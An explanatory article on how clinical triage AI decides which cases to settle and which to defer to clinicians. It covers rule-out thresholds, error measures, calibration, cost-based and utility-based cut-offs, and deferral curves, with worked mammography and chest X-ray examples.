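# Selective prediction and deferral thresholds for AI in clinical triage

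## What it means for a triage system to defer

In selective prediction, a machine-learning model answers only the cases that pass a confidence test and withholds its answer on the rest. In medicine, the withheld cases usually go to a clinician or for further testing, and this hand-over is called deferral. In screening, for example, most images show no disease, but a radiologist reads all of them. A model that settled the clearly normal images would free reading time for the others. How much time it frees and how many sick patients it wrongly clears depend on the threshold, which is the chosen score at which the handling of a case changes.

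Suppose a model screens chest X-rays from an emergency department for pneumonia. It gives each X-ray a score between 0 and 1, with higher scores when pneumonia is more likely, and one patient's X-ray scores 0.07. The patient's care then depends on how the department uses the score, and three arrangements are common.

### Three layouts

The simplest deferral system has a single rule-out threshold. If the department sets it at 0.10, the system reports films that score below 0.10 as negative without a radiologist looking at them, and sends the rest to a radiologist for an ordinary reading. Mastrianni, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *A theory of ROC analysis of rule-out and rule-in diagnostics*, analyse this arrangement for mammography under its traditional name, "believe the negative", in which a patient counts as positive only if the model and the radiologist both classify the patient as positive.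 The radiologist can therefore correct the model's false positives but not its false negatives, so the pair's sensitivity can never exceed the model's at that threshold.

A rule-out device does less harm when its misses overlap with the radiologist's. If the radiologist would also have missed the pneumonia on a ruled-out film, skipping the reading did not harm that patient. Mastrianni and colleagues prove a general version of this for several standard statistical models of two correlated scores. The device and radiologist together perform better the more they agree on diseased patients, and worse the more they agree on healthy ones, because the device then mostly removes films the radiologist would have cleared anyway and leaves the false alarms in place. They also point out that a single radiologist normally reads each image in the United States, so a ruled-out patient there may get no human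 reading. Many European countries use two readers, which makes prospective studies of rule-out devices easier to run.

A second threshold near the top of the scale, say at 0.85, creates three zones. The film at 0.07 is still a rule-out. A film at 0.92 goes straight to escalation, which in breast screening would mean calling the woman back. Everything between the two cut-offs goes to a clinician. Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Defining operational safety in clinical artificial intelligence systems*, call the middle a "gray zone" and require human review of it. In their scheme, clinicians state how reliable a rule-out and a rule-in must be, and local data determine the cut-offs that meet those requirements. Stricter requirements shrink the two outer zones and widen the middle one, so greater safety means clinicians read more films.

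In the third layout, a clinician decides every case and sees the model's prediction only when it passes some reliability check. Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2025), in *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall*, built such a display for cases of acute respiratory failure in hospital patients. Their model scores pneumonia, heart failure and chronic obstructive pulmonary disease separately. When the system withholds a score, the clinician sees "the model defers to you" instead. The other scores stay visible, so a clinician may see a score for heart failure but not for pneumonia in the same patient.

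Jabbour and colleagues used the known diagnoses to decide which predictions to hide, because they wanted to study the clinicians rather than the deferral mechanism. A hospital can't do this in practice because it doesn't yet know the diagnoses. Brown, Wrenn and colleagues (2026), in *Auditor models to suppress poor artificial intelligence predictions*, use a second model instead. In their emergency-triage task, the first model predicts whether a patient will die during the visit or enter intensive care within 24 hours. The second model, called an auditor, predicts whether the first is likely to be wrong or highly uncertain, and the system hides the predictions the auditor flags.

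The harm from a bad threshold depends on what the threshold controls. A rule-out threshold that is too high leaves some sick patients' cases unread. A display rule that is too permissive shows a misleading number to a clinician who is also looking at the patient, and who may or may not follow it. Withholding a prediction also differs somewhat from having no AI, because the clinician knows that the model processed the case and that its answer is missing.

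### Ruled out, or only read later

"Triage" also covers software that only changes the order of the queue. The US FDA has a product class for radiology software that identifies or prioritises time-sensitive images for review and provides no other information from its analysis. One such device, whose entry Innolitics reproduces, flags suspicious screening mammograms within the standard worklist, and the radiologist still reads the unflagged ones.

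With this kind of software, the X-ray that scored 0.07 would wait near the end of the list. If the patient does have pneumonia, the low score delays the reading. Under a rule-out threshold, the same score would mean that no human reads the X-ray at all. The evidence regulators ask for reflects this difference. The federal rule for this class of software, in FindLaw's *Radiological computer aided triage and notification software*, gives improved time to review as an example of triage effectiveness. Evidence that a device speeds up the review of urgent films doesn't show that the rest can safely be skipped. Anyone judging a "triage" product can start by asking whether a human will eventually look at every image.

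### The measures, on 1,000 invented patients

Suppose 1,000 patients have a chest X-ray, 50 of them have pneumonia, and the department uses the single threshold of 0.10.

| | Pneumonia | No pneumonia | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score 0.10 or above: a radiologist reads the film | 47 (true positives, TP) | 353 (false positives, FP) | 400 |
| Score below 0.10: ruled out | 3 (false negatives, FN) | 597 (true negatives, TN) | 600 |
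| Total | 50 | 950 | 1,000 |

"Positive" in this table means only that the film goes on to a radiologist. All the basic measures come from these four cells.

| Measure | Formula | Value here |
|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity | TP / (TP + FN) | 47 / 50 = 94% |
| Specificity | TN / (TN + FP) | 597 / 950 = 62.8% |
| Negative predictive value (NPV) | TN / (TN + FN) | 597 / 600 = 99.5% |
| False omission rate | FN / (TN + FN), or 1 − NPV | 3 / 600 = 0.5% |
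| Yield | (TN + FN) / all cases | 600 / 1,000 = 60% |
| Coverage | cases the model settles / all cases | 600 / 1,000 = 60% |
| Deferral rate | 1 − coverage | 40% |
| Selective risk | errors among settled cases / settled cases | 3 / 600 = 0.5% |

The three pneumonia patients the model cleared are 0.5% of all the patients it cleared, but 6% of the 50 who had pneumonia. The first figure is the false omission rate, and it depends heavily on how common the disease is. So does the negative predictive value, which is 100% minus the false omission rate and means little unless the prevalence is known. A department that ruled out pneumonia in all 1,000 patients without looking at a single film would have a negative predictive value of 95%. If 10 patients in 1,000 had pneumonia instead of 50, with sensitivity and specificity unchanged, the false omission rate would fall to about 0.1%, although the model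 would still clear 6% of the patients with pneumonia.

It is also an average over all films below the threshold. Films that score 0.01 raise it and films that score 0.09 lower it, so a patient just below the threshold has a higher risk than the average suggests.

Moving the threshold changes the whole table. F_D(t) is the share of diseased patients who score below t, and F_N(t) is the same share among patients without the disease. Ignoring ties at the threshold, sensitivity is 1 − F_D(t), and the false positive fraction, which is one minus specificity, is 1 − F_N(t). Raising t rules out more films from both groups, which increases yield but lowers sensitivity. How favourable this trade-off is depends on how well the scores separate the two groups.

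Coverage and selective risk come from machine learning and have a more general definition. Ruggieri and Pugnana (2025), in *Things Machine Learning Models Know That They Don’t Know*, write a selective predictor as a pair (f, g). The predictor f gives an answer for case x, and the selection function g(x) equals 1 if the system releases that answer and 0 if it abstains. Usually g is a cut-off on confidence: g(x) = 1 when the confidence in f(x) is greater than a threshold τ. With ℓ for the loss, which is 1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a right one, and E for the average over patients:

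coverage: φ = E[g(X)]

selective risk: R = E[ℓ(f(X), Y) · g(X)] / φ

With a rule-out threshold alone, selective risk equals the false omission rate, and coverage equals the yield. The measures in each pair differ once the model also rules cases in. Suppose 40 of the 400 deferred films score above 0.85, and 36 of those patients have pneumonia. The positive predictive value of a rule-in, the share of ruled-in cases that have the disease, is 36/40, or 90%. The model now settles 640 cases, so coverage is 64% while the yield stays at 60%. Selective risk becomes (3 + 4)/640, about 1.1%, which gives equal weight to wrongly clearing a patient and wrongly escalating one. Few clinicians would weigh those errors equally, so a team has to choose which error to limit before it chooses any threshold.

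When the model only shows or hides its predictions, coverage has to mean the share of predictions shown, because the clinician settles every case.

Confidence also differs from the disease score. For a yes-or-no question with disease probability p, confidence in the likelier answer is the larger of p and 1 − p, so the film at 0.07 has a confidence of 0.93. A confidence cut-off of 0.90 releases answers for films that score below 0.10 or above 0.90 and defers the rest, which is the three-zone layout with symmetric thresholds. A single rule-out threshold, by contrast, sends a film that scores 0.99 to the radiologist even though its confidence is also 0.99.

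None of these measures cover what happens to the deferred patients. Konuk, Welch and colleagues, in *A framework for assessing joint human-AI systems based on uncertainty estimation*, argue that a model judged only on selective risk can look best when it always abstains. They count the model's and the doctor's errors together. If the radiologist misjudged 30 of the 400 deferred films in the single-threshold example, the joint error rate would be (3 + 30)/1,000, or 3.3%, and most of the errors would be the radiologist's.

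### The reject option, from Chow to neural networks

The idea is older than medical AI. Chow (1957) designed an optimum system for recognising printed characters that gave separate weights to errors, rejections and correct readings. His *On optimum recognition error and reject tradeoff* (1970) set out the best rejection rule and the general relation between the error and rejection rates. If an error has a loss of 1, a rejection has a loss of λ, and the likeliest answer has probability p_max, then the expected loss from answering is 1 − p_max. The system should therefore answer when p_max is at least 1 − λ and reject otherwise. El-Yaniv and Wiener (2010), in *On the Foundations of Noise-free Selective Classification*, adopted the term "selective classification", named medical diagnosis among its uses, and studied the trade-off between risk and coverage. A user could then choose a tolerable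 error rate and seek the largest coverage that meets it, without having to assign a loss to rejection. Geifman and El-Yaniv (2017), in *Selective Classification for Deep Neural Networks*, extended this to deep networks. Their method takes a trained network, uses its largest output as the confidence, and searches a labelled sample for a threshold that keeps the error below the target with high probability.

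*Second opinion needed*, a review of uncertainty in medical machine learning, notes that a deferral rule based on a cost can be converted into one based on an error limit, and vice versa. The practical difference is whether a department has to state a cost or an error limit beforehand. Geifman and El-Yaniv chose the error limit because meaningful costs, such as the cost of disengaging an autopilot, are often hard to obtain.

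### When the score has to be a true probability

A score is calibrated when it matches observed frequencies. For example, of films that score about 0.07, about 7 in 100 should turn out to show pneumonia. Chow's rule requires calibrated scores because it compares the score directly with the penalty for deferring. A department can choose a threshold without calibrated scores by trying cut-offs on labelled cases.

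Squaring every score in the example shows why. The film at 0.07 now scores 0.0049, and the threshold of 0.10 becomes 0.01. The films stay in the same order, the same 600 patients fall below the threshold, and no figure in either table changes. But the scores are now wrong as probabilities, because a film with a 7% chance of pneumonia scores about 0.5%. Conversely, a model that gives every patient a score of 0.05 is perfectly calibrated in this population but useless for triage, because it ranks no patient above another.

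Geifman and El-Yaniv therefore require only that the confidence score rank predictions coherently. They use the network's softmax outputs, which look like probabilities because they are positive and sum to one, but they don't assume that the outputs are probabilities. They add that if the ranking is poor, the error bound their method returns can be far from the target.

Squared scores can make a system using Chow's rule answer cases it should reject. If the penalty for a rejection is 0.05, the system should answer only when its confidence is at least 0.95. A film with a true 20% chance of pneumonia gets a squared score of 0.04, so the system clears it with an apparent confidence of 0.96, at four times the risk the rule was meant to allow. *Multiple Reject Thresholds for Improving Classification Reliability* (2000) shows formally that when the estimated probabilities contain errors, Chow's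 rule no longer gives the best trade-off, and separate thresholds for each class can do better.

Calibration also matters whenever a person reads the score. Jabbour and colleagues recalibrated their model so that 50 on a 100-point scale marked a positive finding for all three diseases. Otherwise, the same score could have meant different things for diseases shown on the same screen. Researchers usually summarize calibration with the expected calibration error, which averages the gap between score and observed frequency, and the Brier score, which is the mean squared difference between score and outcome. The Brier score also reflects how well the scores separate positive from negative cases. Konuk and colleagues treat both as measures of the estimate's quality and consider its usefulness in a workflow separately.

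Good ranking and good calibration don't protect against errors on an X-ray unlike anything in the training data. *Classification with Reject Option* (2025) separates ambiguity rejection, for cases where the evidence points both ways, from novelty rejection, for cases from a region with little or no training data. A confidence threshold is designed for ambiguity. A child's X-ray given to a model trained on adults may still score 0.02 and pass as a confident rule-out. Catching it requires checking the input rather than the answer. Ruggieri and Pugnana cite a healthcare example in which an outlier detector withholds predictions for patients younger than those in the training set.

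## Choosing which errors to limit, and how tightly

Selective risk, the error rate among the cases a model decides without deferring, is a poor measure to limit when the disease is rare. In *A novel statistical framework for quantifying risks and benefits of AI automation*, Bernstein, Chung and colleagues (2026) studied 114,229 screening mammograms from one American centre, of which 864 (0.76%) were followed by a breast cancer diagnosis within a year. Software that cleared every exam would miss all of these cancers, yet its selective risk would be only 0.76%, within a 1% limit.

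Overall accuracy can mislead with more common conditions too. Kodama, Ohnuma and colleagues (2026), in *Identifying Mild Cognitive Impairment from Routinely Collected Physical, Functional and Psychosocial Measures*, built a model to select which older people at health check-ups in Akita, Japan, should take a formal cognitive test. Of the 795 people in their test set, 227 had mild cognitive impairment. At the default cut-off of 0.5, the model classified about 75% of people correctly, compared with 71% if nobody had been referred, but it missed 166 of the 227 with impairment.

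The limit therefore has to apply to missed disease alone, and a team has to decide what to divide the misses by.

### One set of misses, three rates

The misses can be a share of the patients with the disease (one minus sensitivity), of the patients the model cleared (the false omission rate), or of everyone screened. With π for the prevalence, the three are linked:

misses per person screened = π × (1 − sensitivity) = yield × false omission rate

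The same missed cases can produce very different error rates, depending on the denominator. *Large-Scale Study on AI’s Impact on Identifying Chest Radiographs* (2024) covers 14,057 outpatient X-rays, about 29% of which showed something that needed action. The software correctly cleared 20.6% of all films. It missed 1.1% of the films with actionable disease. Those misses made up 0.3% of all films, which works out to about 1.5% of the films it cleared. Anyone comparing two products needs to know which of these rates each vendor is quoting.

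A minimum sensitivity gives patients with the disease the same protection against being missed at any clinic with a similar mix of mild and severe cases, but the number missed still rises with the disease's prevalence. At 94% sensitivity, a clinic where 5% of patients are ill misses 3 of every 1,000 it screens, while one where 20% are ill misses 12.

A limit on the false omission rate caps the risk that a cleared patient has the condition, but if the limit is higher than the prevalence, a system can meet it by clearing everyone. For example, one policy Kim and colleagues suggest for high-volume screening requires a negative predictive value of at least 99%, which means a false omission rate of at most 1%. Clearing everyone in Bernstein and colleagues' population would meet that requirement.

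Misses per 1,000 patients screened is the natural measure of a programme's total harm. However, a model that clears very few patients can stay within a limit on this rate even if many of those it clears are ill. If it clears ten patients out of 1,000 and one of them is ill, the rate is only 1 per 1,000 screened, but a tenth of the cleared patients are ill.

Using two limits together covers some of these gaps. Shafie, Hamilton and colleagues (2026), in *TRUST*, set a sensitivity target for mammography models and also put an upper confidence bound on the cancer rate among the cleared exams. Their results also show that a looser limit can save little reading. On 5,997 screening cases from Newfoundland and Labrador, 149 of them with cancer, their best model cleared 19.7% at a target of 98% sensitivity and 21.7% at 95%. The looser target leaves about 118 fewer exams to read but permits seven missed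 cancers instead of two.

### Putting a price on a miss

A team can derive the threshold from costs instead of choosing a tolerable rate. Let p be the probability that a patient has the disease, M the cost of missing it and R the cost of a review, with both costs in the same unit. Clearing the patient has an expected cost of p × M. Sending the patient for review costs R, assuming for now that the reviewer always finds the disease. The model should rule the patient out when

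p × M < R, which is the same as p < R / M

If a miss counts as much as 1,000 reviews, the cut-off is 1/1,000, or 0.1%. If it counts as much as 200, the cut-off is 0.5%. Chow's rule makes the same kind of comparison but gives every error the same weight, while the version here counts only misses.

Real reviewers overlook some disease and raise some false alarms, and both make a review less valuable. Suppose the reviewer finds a share s of the disease and wrongly flags a share f of healthy patients, at a cost of A each time. The condition becomes

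p × s × M < R + (1 − p) × f × A

The cut-off doubles to about 0.2% if M stays at 1,000 reviews, the reviewer finds 80% of disease cases and wrongly flags 6% of healthy patients, and a false alarm counts as much as 10 reviews.

Every threshold implies how many unnecessary reviews are worth accepting to avoid one missed cancer, even if the team setting it would rather not make that judgement. A common default is the threshold that maximises Youden's J, which is sensitivity plus specificity minus one. Bernstein and colleagues call this threshold "mathematically optimal", and in their data it falls at a score of 0.20. But J weights a percentage point of sensitivity the same as a percentage point of specificity. In their sample, a point of sensitivity is about 8.6 cancers and a point of specificity is about 1,134 healthy exams, so the threshold is optimal only if one missed cancer is as bad as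 131 unnecessary reviews. That ratio comes entirely from the prevalence of cancer in the sample, not from anyone's judgement about the relative harms.

Kodama and colleagues used decision-curve analysis to test their model across a range of trade-offs between missed cases and unnecessary assessments. The model did better than either assessing everyone or assessing no one for cut-offs from 0.15 to 0.60. A cut-off of 0.15 corresponds to treating a missed case as roughly six times as bad as an unnecessary assessment. Anyone who thinks a missed case is worse than that should assess everyone instead of using the model.

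### Fixing the predictive value instead

Kim and colleagues choose the cut-off from the negative predictive value that clinicians require, so they don't have to specify how much worse one type of error is than another. They try every score in the local data as a cut-off and keep the highest one for which the cases below it, as a group, meet that target.

The target applies to the average risk among all cleared patients, while the cost rule applies to the risk of the patient at the cut-off, which is higher. Counts from Bernstein and colleagues show how much the two risks can differ. They scored every exam with Mirai, an open-source model that estimates the risk of breast cancer within a year. The table splits the lowest-scoring exams into bands.

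| Mirai score | Exams | Cancers | Cancers radiologists had recalled | Cancer rate in this band | Cancer rate in this band and all lower ones |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Up to 0.02 | 11,287 | 3 | 2 | 0.03% | 0.03% |
| 0.02 to 0.03 | 12,759 | 14 | 9 | 0.11% | 0.07% |
| 0.03 to 0.04 | 9,520 | 14 | 7 | 0.15% | 0.09% |
| 0.04 to 0.05 | 7,561 | 18 | 12 | 0.24% | 0.12% |

A target of 99.9% for the negative predictive value sets the cut-off at 0.04 and clears 29% of all exams. A rule that counts one missed cancer as equal to 1,000 reviews sets it at 0.02 and clears 10%, because the cancer rate in the next band is slightly above 0.1%. The exact cut-off under this rule is uncertain because each band has so few cancers, but a department that wants to clear no patient with a risk above 0.1% shouldn't state its target as a negative predictive value of 99.9%.

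The table also shows that Mirai's scores are not probabilities in this population, since exams that scored between 0.04 and 0.05 had a cancer rate of 0.24%. A team that applied a cut-off of 0.001 to the raw scores would clear nobody, because every exam scored above 0.01.

When Kim and colleagues set the utilities so that missing a cancer was unacceptable, the best policy cleared no one. When they required only that no cancer appear among the cleared exams in their sample of 1,000, one commercial product cleared 290 exams and another cleared 167. The product that cleared fewer exams had the higher area under the ROC curve (0.928 against 0.882), the usual summary of how well scores separate sick from healthy patients. A hospital should therefore set its limit before it chooses a product. Cut-offs this strict depend on a few cancers with unusually low scores, and Kim and colleagues warn that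 such cut-offs may be unstable.

### Misses that a radiologist would have caught

So far every cancer among the cleared exams has counted as a miss, but radiologists miss some of those cancers too. Bernstein and colleagues had the radiologists' original decisions for every exam, so they could separate the misses that a rule-out device would add from those that would have happened anyway. They define three rates, all with the number of ruled-out exams as the denominator:

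- The gross false omission rate counts every cancer among the ruled-out exams.
- The net rate counts only those that the radiologist had recalled, meaning called back for further tests.
- The adjusted net rate starts from the net count and subtracts cancers that radiologists originally missed among the retained exams but might now find, because they have fewer exams to read and more of those exams contain cancer.

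| | Rule out at 0.05 or below | Rule out at 0.20 or below |
|---|---|---|
| Exams ruled out | 41,127 (36%) | 85,220 (75%) |
| Cancers among them | 49 | 223 |
| Of those, recalled by radiologists | 30 | 141 |
| Gross false omission rate | 0.12% | 0.26% |
| Net false omission rate | 0.07% | 0.17% |
| Cancers radiologists had missed among retained exams | 129 | 66 |
| Added misses if radiologists now find 10% of those | 17 | 134 |
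| Added misses if they find 30% | none | 121 |
| False recalls avoided | 2,444 | 5,803 |

The paper's most attractive result is that ruling out at a score of 0.05 removes 36% of the caseload with no additional missed cancers. This result depends on the 30% in the second-last row. Ruling out at 0.05 loses 30 cancers that radiologists had found. If radiologists found 30% of the 129 cancers they had missed, they would gain about 39, more than offsetting the loss. If they found only 10%, they would gain about 13, leaving 17 additional misses. The break-even point is 30 out of 129, or 23%.

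Bernstein and colleagues say that the true value of that percentage is unknown, and they tried values from 10% to 70%. Some of the 129 cancers may not have been visible on the mammogram, which would limit how many even an attentive reader could find. Reader studies would need to test whether clinicians really do read retained cases better. At 0.20 the assumption hardly matters, because finding all 66 of the cancers originally missed would still leave 75 extra misses.

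Even if the total number of missed cancers doesn't rise, different women are harmed. Thirty women whose cancers a radiologist had caught would not be recalled, while cancers that had been missed in other women would be caught. A programme may accept that exchange, but nobody could tell from the phrase "no additional missed cancers" that it is happening.

The choice between gross and net also changes the result of the cost rule. The radiologists had recalled 7 of the 14 cancers in the band from 0.03 to 0.04, so clearing those 9,520 exams adds misses at a rate of 0.07%. In the next band the rate is 0.16%. If one miss counts as much as 1,000 reviews and only added misses are included, the cut-off moves from 0.02 to 0.04, and the yield rises from 10% to 29%. The net count is the right one for judging the effect of the workflow change, as long as the radiologists who missed those cancers are typical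 of the ones working there now. The gross count still describes the risk that a cleared patient has cancer.

### Expected utility

The band-by-band calculation leaves out a benefit in the last row of the table, the healthy women who avoid a false recall. Fan, Thompson and colleagues (2025), most of whom work at the FDA, weigh this benefit against missed cancers in *Use of Expected Utility (EU) to Evaluate Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Rule-Out Devices*. They note that developers typically apply the device to old exams and assume that radiologists would have read the remaining ones exactly as they did. Under that assumption the device can only remove recalls, so sensitivity must fall or stay the same and specificity must rise or stay the same. Those two figures alone aren't enough to determine whether the result is better.

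Their solution is to give each of the four outcomes a utility, U, and to express the trade-off as a single number:

relative utility = (U of a true positive − U of a false negative) / (U of a true negative − U of a false positive)

For mammography in the United States they use 162, an earlier estimate inferred from how radiologists behave. It means that catching a cancer instead of missing it is worth as much as sparing 162 healthy women a recall. For European double reading they estimate 111. With the relative utility fixed, a workflow's detection rate and recall rate are enough to rank it:

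score = detection rate − recall rate / (1 + relative utility)

This helps because screening programmes rarely know the true status of the women they didn't recall. Fan and colleagues applied it to a Norwegian study of 122,969 mammograms. Per 10,000 women, ordinary reading led to 320 recalls and found 61 cancers. Ruling out half of the exams would have led to 210 recalls and found 58 cancers. That is about 37 recalls avoided for each additional cancer missed, far fewer than the 112 needed to keep expected utility the same. Ruling out 30% or 70% also lowered expected utility. In an American dataset, a device that ruled out 19% of exams left utility almost unchanged, with a 72% probability that it had risen.

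Fan and colleagues call the loss in the Norwegian data relatively small, about 10% even when the device rules out 70% of exams, and suggest that the saved reading time might make up for it. Expressed in cancers, that loss is 8 out of 61 per 10,000 women. Their formula leaves out reading time, so a department has to account for it separately.

The Bernstein counts show roughly how much the saved reading time would have to be worth. At a score of 0.05, the 30 lost cancers are equivalent to 4,860 false recalls, using the American rate of 162 false recalls per cancer. The device avoids 2,444 false recalls, leaving a deficit of 2,416. The 41,127 saved readings cover that deficit only if one false recall counts as no more than about 17 readings. At a score of 0.20, the limit drops to 5 readings.

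Bernstein and colleagues object that relative utilities are hard to define and hard to justify ethically or economically. The estimate of 162 assumes that experienced radiologists already operate at the best point on their curve, and Fan and colleagues note that it varies with the statistical model and the method of confirming cancers. The Dutch study *Finding the optimal recall rate in breast cancer screening* suggests why the estimate might be imprecise. It collected continuous suspicion scores from 21 radiologists during routine reading and found that lowering their recall rate would miss many cancers, while raising it would find few more. When the curve bends that sharply, a wide range of relative utilities would lead to much the same recall rate, so it is hard to infer the radiologists' relative utility from their recall rate.

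Asking patients gives a different kind of evidence. *Patient preferences for breast cancer screening*, a review for the Canadian Task Force on Preventive Health Care, estimates that a positive mammogram, before further tests, probably lowers quality of life by 0.07 on a scale where 1 is full health. If a woman waited four weeks for the all-clear, that would equal losing about two days of full health. The review puts the loss at 0.03 to 0.04 after a false alarm has been resolved, so the total loss depends heavily on how long the worry lasts.

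A threshold set without explicit utilities, such as one that maximizes Youden's J, still implies a judgment about how bad each type of error is relative to the other. The objection to utilities is fair, but stating them at least lets a clinician or a patient dispute them.

### Graver and lesser misses

All of these methods weight every missed case equally. Plesner, Müller and colleagues (2024), in *Using AI to Identify Unremarkable Chest Radiographs for Automatic Reporting*, tested whether that is reasonable. They took chest X-rays from 1,961 patients at four Danish hospitals and set a commercial AI tool to match the 87.2% sensitivity of the radiologists' reports. The tool and the reports each missed 158 of the 1,231 abnormal X-rays. A radiologist graded every miss without knowing whether it came from the tool or a report.

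| Grade of miss | AI | Radiologists' reports |
|---|---|---|
| Critical | 27 | 14 |
| Clinically significant | 51 | 44 |
| Clinically insignificant | 80 | 100 |

RSNA's *AI Can Help Rule Out Abnormal Pathology on Chest X-rays* (2024), the press release that accompanied the study, defines a critical miss as one that would make the radiologist phone the referring doctor, check the patient's file or ask for follow-up imaging. With the same number of misses overall, the AI made nearly twice as many critical ones as the radiologists. Plesner said this was because radiologists interpret a film in light of the clinical situation and the AI does not.

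The tool matched the reports on critical misses only at a sensitivity of 95.4% or more. It could clear 53% of the unremarkable films at 98% sensitivity and 25% at 99.9%. The study is from 2024, used one product off-label and relied on a single grader, so these figures may not hold for newer tools. Even for those tools, showing that an AI is as sensitive as a radiologist wouldn't show that it is as safe.

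One remedy is a separate, stricter limit for critical findings. The group's earlier study, *Autonomous Chest Radiograph Reporting Using AI*, reports sensitivity separately for abnormal and critical films. The AI detected 99.1% of abnormal films and 99.8% of critical ones, compared with 72.3% and 93.5% for the radiologists' reports. At these sensitivities, only 7.8% of all the films were eligible for an automatic report.

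The cost rule can also account for severity. If each type of finding k has probability p_k and missing it costs M_k, the system rules a case out when the sum of p_k × M_k is below R. Suppose one film has a 2% chance of a minor finding whose miss costs as much as 10 reviews, and another has a 0.1% chance of a critical finding whose miss costs as much as 5,000. The expected costs are 0.2 and 5 reviews, so the system should clear the first film and defer the second, although the first is 20 times as likely to be abnormal. The tool in the Danish study couldn't do this directly because it rescaled 85 separate predictions and took the highest as a single score, and the threshold applied to that score.

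### When there aren't enough reviewers

A threshold that meets every error limit may still send clinicians more cases than they can handle. Kodama and colleagues compared two cut-offs for their cognitive screening model and gave figures for a check-up cycle of about 800 people.

| | Cut-off 0.321 | Cut-off 0.169 |
|---|---|---|
| People referred for a cognitive test | about 310 | about 600 |
| Staff time, at 20 minutes each | about 103 hours | about 200 hours |
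| Cases found | 137 | 203 |
| Cases missed | 90 | 24 |

Most of the municipalities can pay for 300 to 350 assessments per cycle, so only the first cut-off is feasible, and it misses 40% of the people with impairment. Kodama and colleagues would accept that miss rate only if the check-up is repeated every year, which gives the programme another chance to find the people it missed.

Whether a 40% miss rate counts as harm depends on what would happen without the model. In mammography, a radiologist would otherwise read every exam, so a woman whom the model rules out loses a reading she would have had. In Akita, there was never enough capacity to test everyone. Testing 308 people chosen at random from the 795 in the test set would have found about 88 cases, while the 308 chosen by the model included 137.

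Kodama and colleagues also advise municipalities with less capacity not to use the model, because at cut-offs below 0.15 it has no advantage over assessing everyone. That reason doesn't support the advice, since a municipality with fewer test slots would need a higher cut-off, and their analysis shows a benefit at cut-offs up to 0.60. The stronger argument against using the model there is that it would miss even more than 40%.

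When a team has too few reviewers to meet its error limit, loosening the limit without saying so is the easiest response and the hardest to detect later. The team can avoid this by writing down the limit before it looks at staffing. If it then can't meet the limit with the staff it has, it can find more reviewers, screen more often, look for a better model or openly decide to accept more misses.

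### Who sets the tolerance, and what to tell patients

A vendor or data scientist can calculate how each threshold performs, but deciding how serious a miss is means making a judgment about other people's health and money. For this reason, Bernstein and colleagues don't recommend a threshold. They leave the choice to policy, based on the institution's tolerance of risk, the law, the supply of radiologists and patients' preferences. *Autonomous reporting of ‘normal’ chest X-rays by artificial intelligence* (Nash, Vaz and colleagues, 2026) proposes a national group for the United Kingdom, including radiologists, radiographers, manufacturers, regulators, patients and the doctors who order the scans. The last two matter most here because they face the consequences of missed cases.

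In the UK the question is still partly hypothetical. Nash and colleagues explain that medical radiation rules require a human operator to sign off each report, which currently prohibits fully autonomous reporting. Data protection law would also give patients a right to opt out of a purely automated diagnosis. There is no settled framework for deciding whether the manufacturer or the hospital is responsible for a mistake. In a survey they cite, 80% of respondents supported the use of AI in radiology, but only 5% endorsed autonomous AI.

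Nash and colleagues want AI-produced reports to carry a label, and patients to know who is responsible for the diagnosis and how to ask for a radiologist's opinion. They also point out that a lifelong smoker with a cough and weight loss may still need a CT scan after a normal X-ray.

Hospitals could also give patients the numbers, but even an accurate comparison can mislead. In the Bernstein data, about 12 in every 10,000 women ruled out at a score of 0.05 had cancer within a year. Had radiologists read the same women's exams, they would have missed about 5 cancers in 10,000, and that is the comparison a patient needs. A hospital could also truthfully tell her that her risk after an AI all-clear is no higher than after an average all-clear from a radiologist, since about 14 in 10,000 of all the women radiologists cleared had cancer within a year. That would mislead her, because women with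 low scores were at lower risk to begin with.

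## Drawing the deferral curve and the safe-yield frontier

Once a team has decided which error to limit, it needs to know how much of that error each threshold would allow and how many cases each would defer. A deferral curve shows both for every threshold at once. To draw one, the team needs a model, a confidence score and a set of labelled cases that the model never saw in training. The procedure has four steps:

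1. Run the model on every case, and record its answer, its confidence and whether the answer was right.
2. Sort the cases from the most confident to the least.
3. Set the threshold so low that the model settles every case, then raise it past one case at a time, so that each step defers the least confident case remaining.
4. After each step, calculate the error rate among the cases the model still settles, and plot it against the share deferred.

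Suppose a model answers ten cases and gets two wrong, the ones ranked third and ninth for confidence.

| Cases deferred | Errors among the rest | Error rate | Error rate with a perfect ordering |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 of 10 | 20% | 20% |
| 1 | 2 of 9 | 22% | 11% |
| 2 | 1 of 8 | 12.5% | 0% |
| 4 | 1 of 6 | 17% | 0% |
| 6 | 1 of 4 | 25% | 0% |
| 8 | 0 of 2 | 0% | 0% |

Deferring cases at random would leave the error rate at 20% on average, however many the model deferred. A perfect ordering would rank both wrong answers lowest and reach zero errors after two deferrals. With the model's own ordering, the second deferral removes a mistake. The next five all remove right answers, so deferring more cases raises the error rate among the remaining answers until the threshold passes the confident mistake.

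As Rabanser and Papernot explain in *What Does It Take to Build a Performant Selective Classifier?* (2025), the perfect curve depends only on the model's accuracy when it answers everything. With a for that accuracy and c for coverage, the lowest possible error is:

0, when c ≤ a

1 − a/c, when c > a

A model that is right on 90% of cases could have no errors left after deferring 10% of them. If it defers only 5%, at least 5.3% of its remaining answers are wrong, whatever confidence score it uses.

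Random deferral is easy to beat, so it helps to compare a confidence score with a simple rule as well. Kutlu, Çolak and Akbulut (2026), in *Convolutional, State-Space and Transformer Liver-Tumor Segmentation Models Trained on Hepatocellular Carcinoma*, tested models that outline liver tumours on CT scans. They ranked the scans by the model's average confidence inside its outline. Every patient had a tumour, but for some scans the model drew no outline at all. Those scans got a confidence of zero, and on one dataset they made up the first 19% of deferrals. A department could send these scans to a radiologist without using a confidence score, so Kutlu and colleagues added a baseline that removes only the scans with empty outlines and then defers at random. Any improvement over this baseline shows what the confidence score adds.

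### One number for a whole curve

Papers often summarise the curve by the area under it. With R(c) for the selective risk at coverage c, the area under the risk-coverage curve (AURC) is

AURC = ∫ R(c) dc, for c from 0 to 1

The area under the risk-coverage curve (AURC) is the average error rate over all coverages, so lower is better. For a model with 90% accuracy, random deferral gives an AURC of 0.10, and a perfect ordering, which defers all the errors first, gives about 0.005. The excess area (E-AURC) is the model's AURC minus the AURC of this perfect ordering. Subtracting it partly corrects for the fact that an accurate model gets a low AURC even with a poor confidence score.

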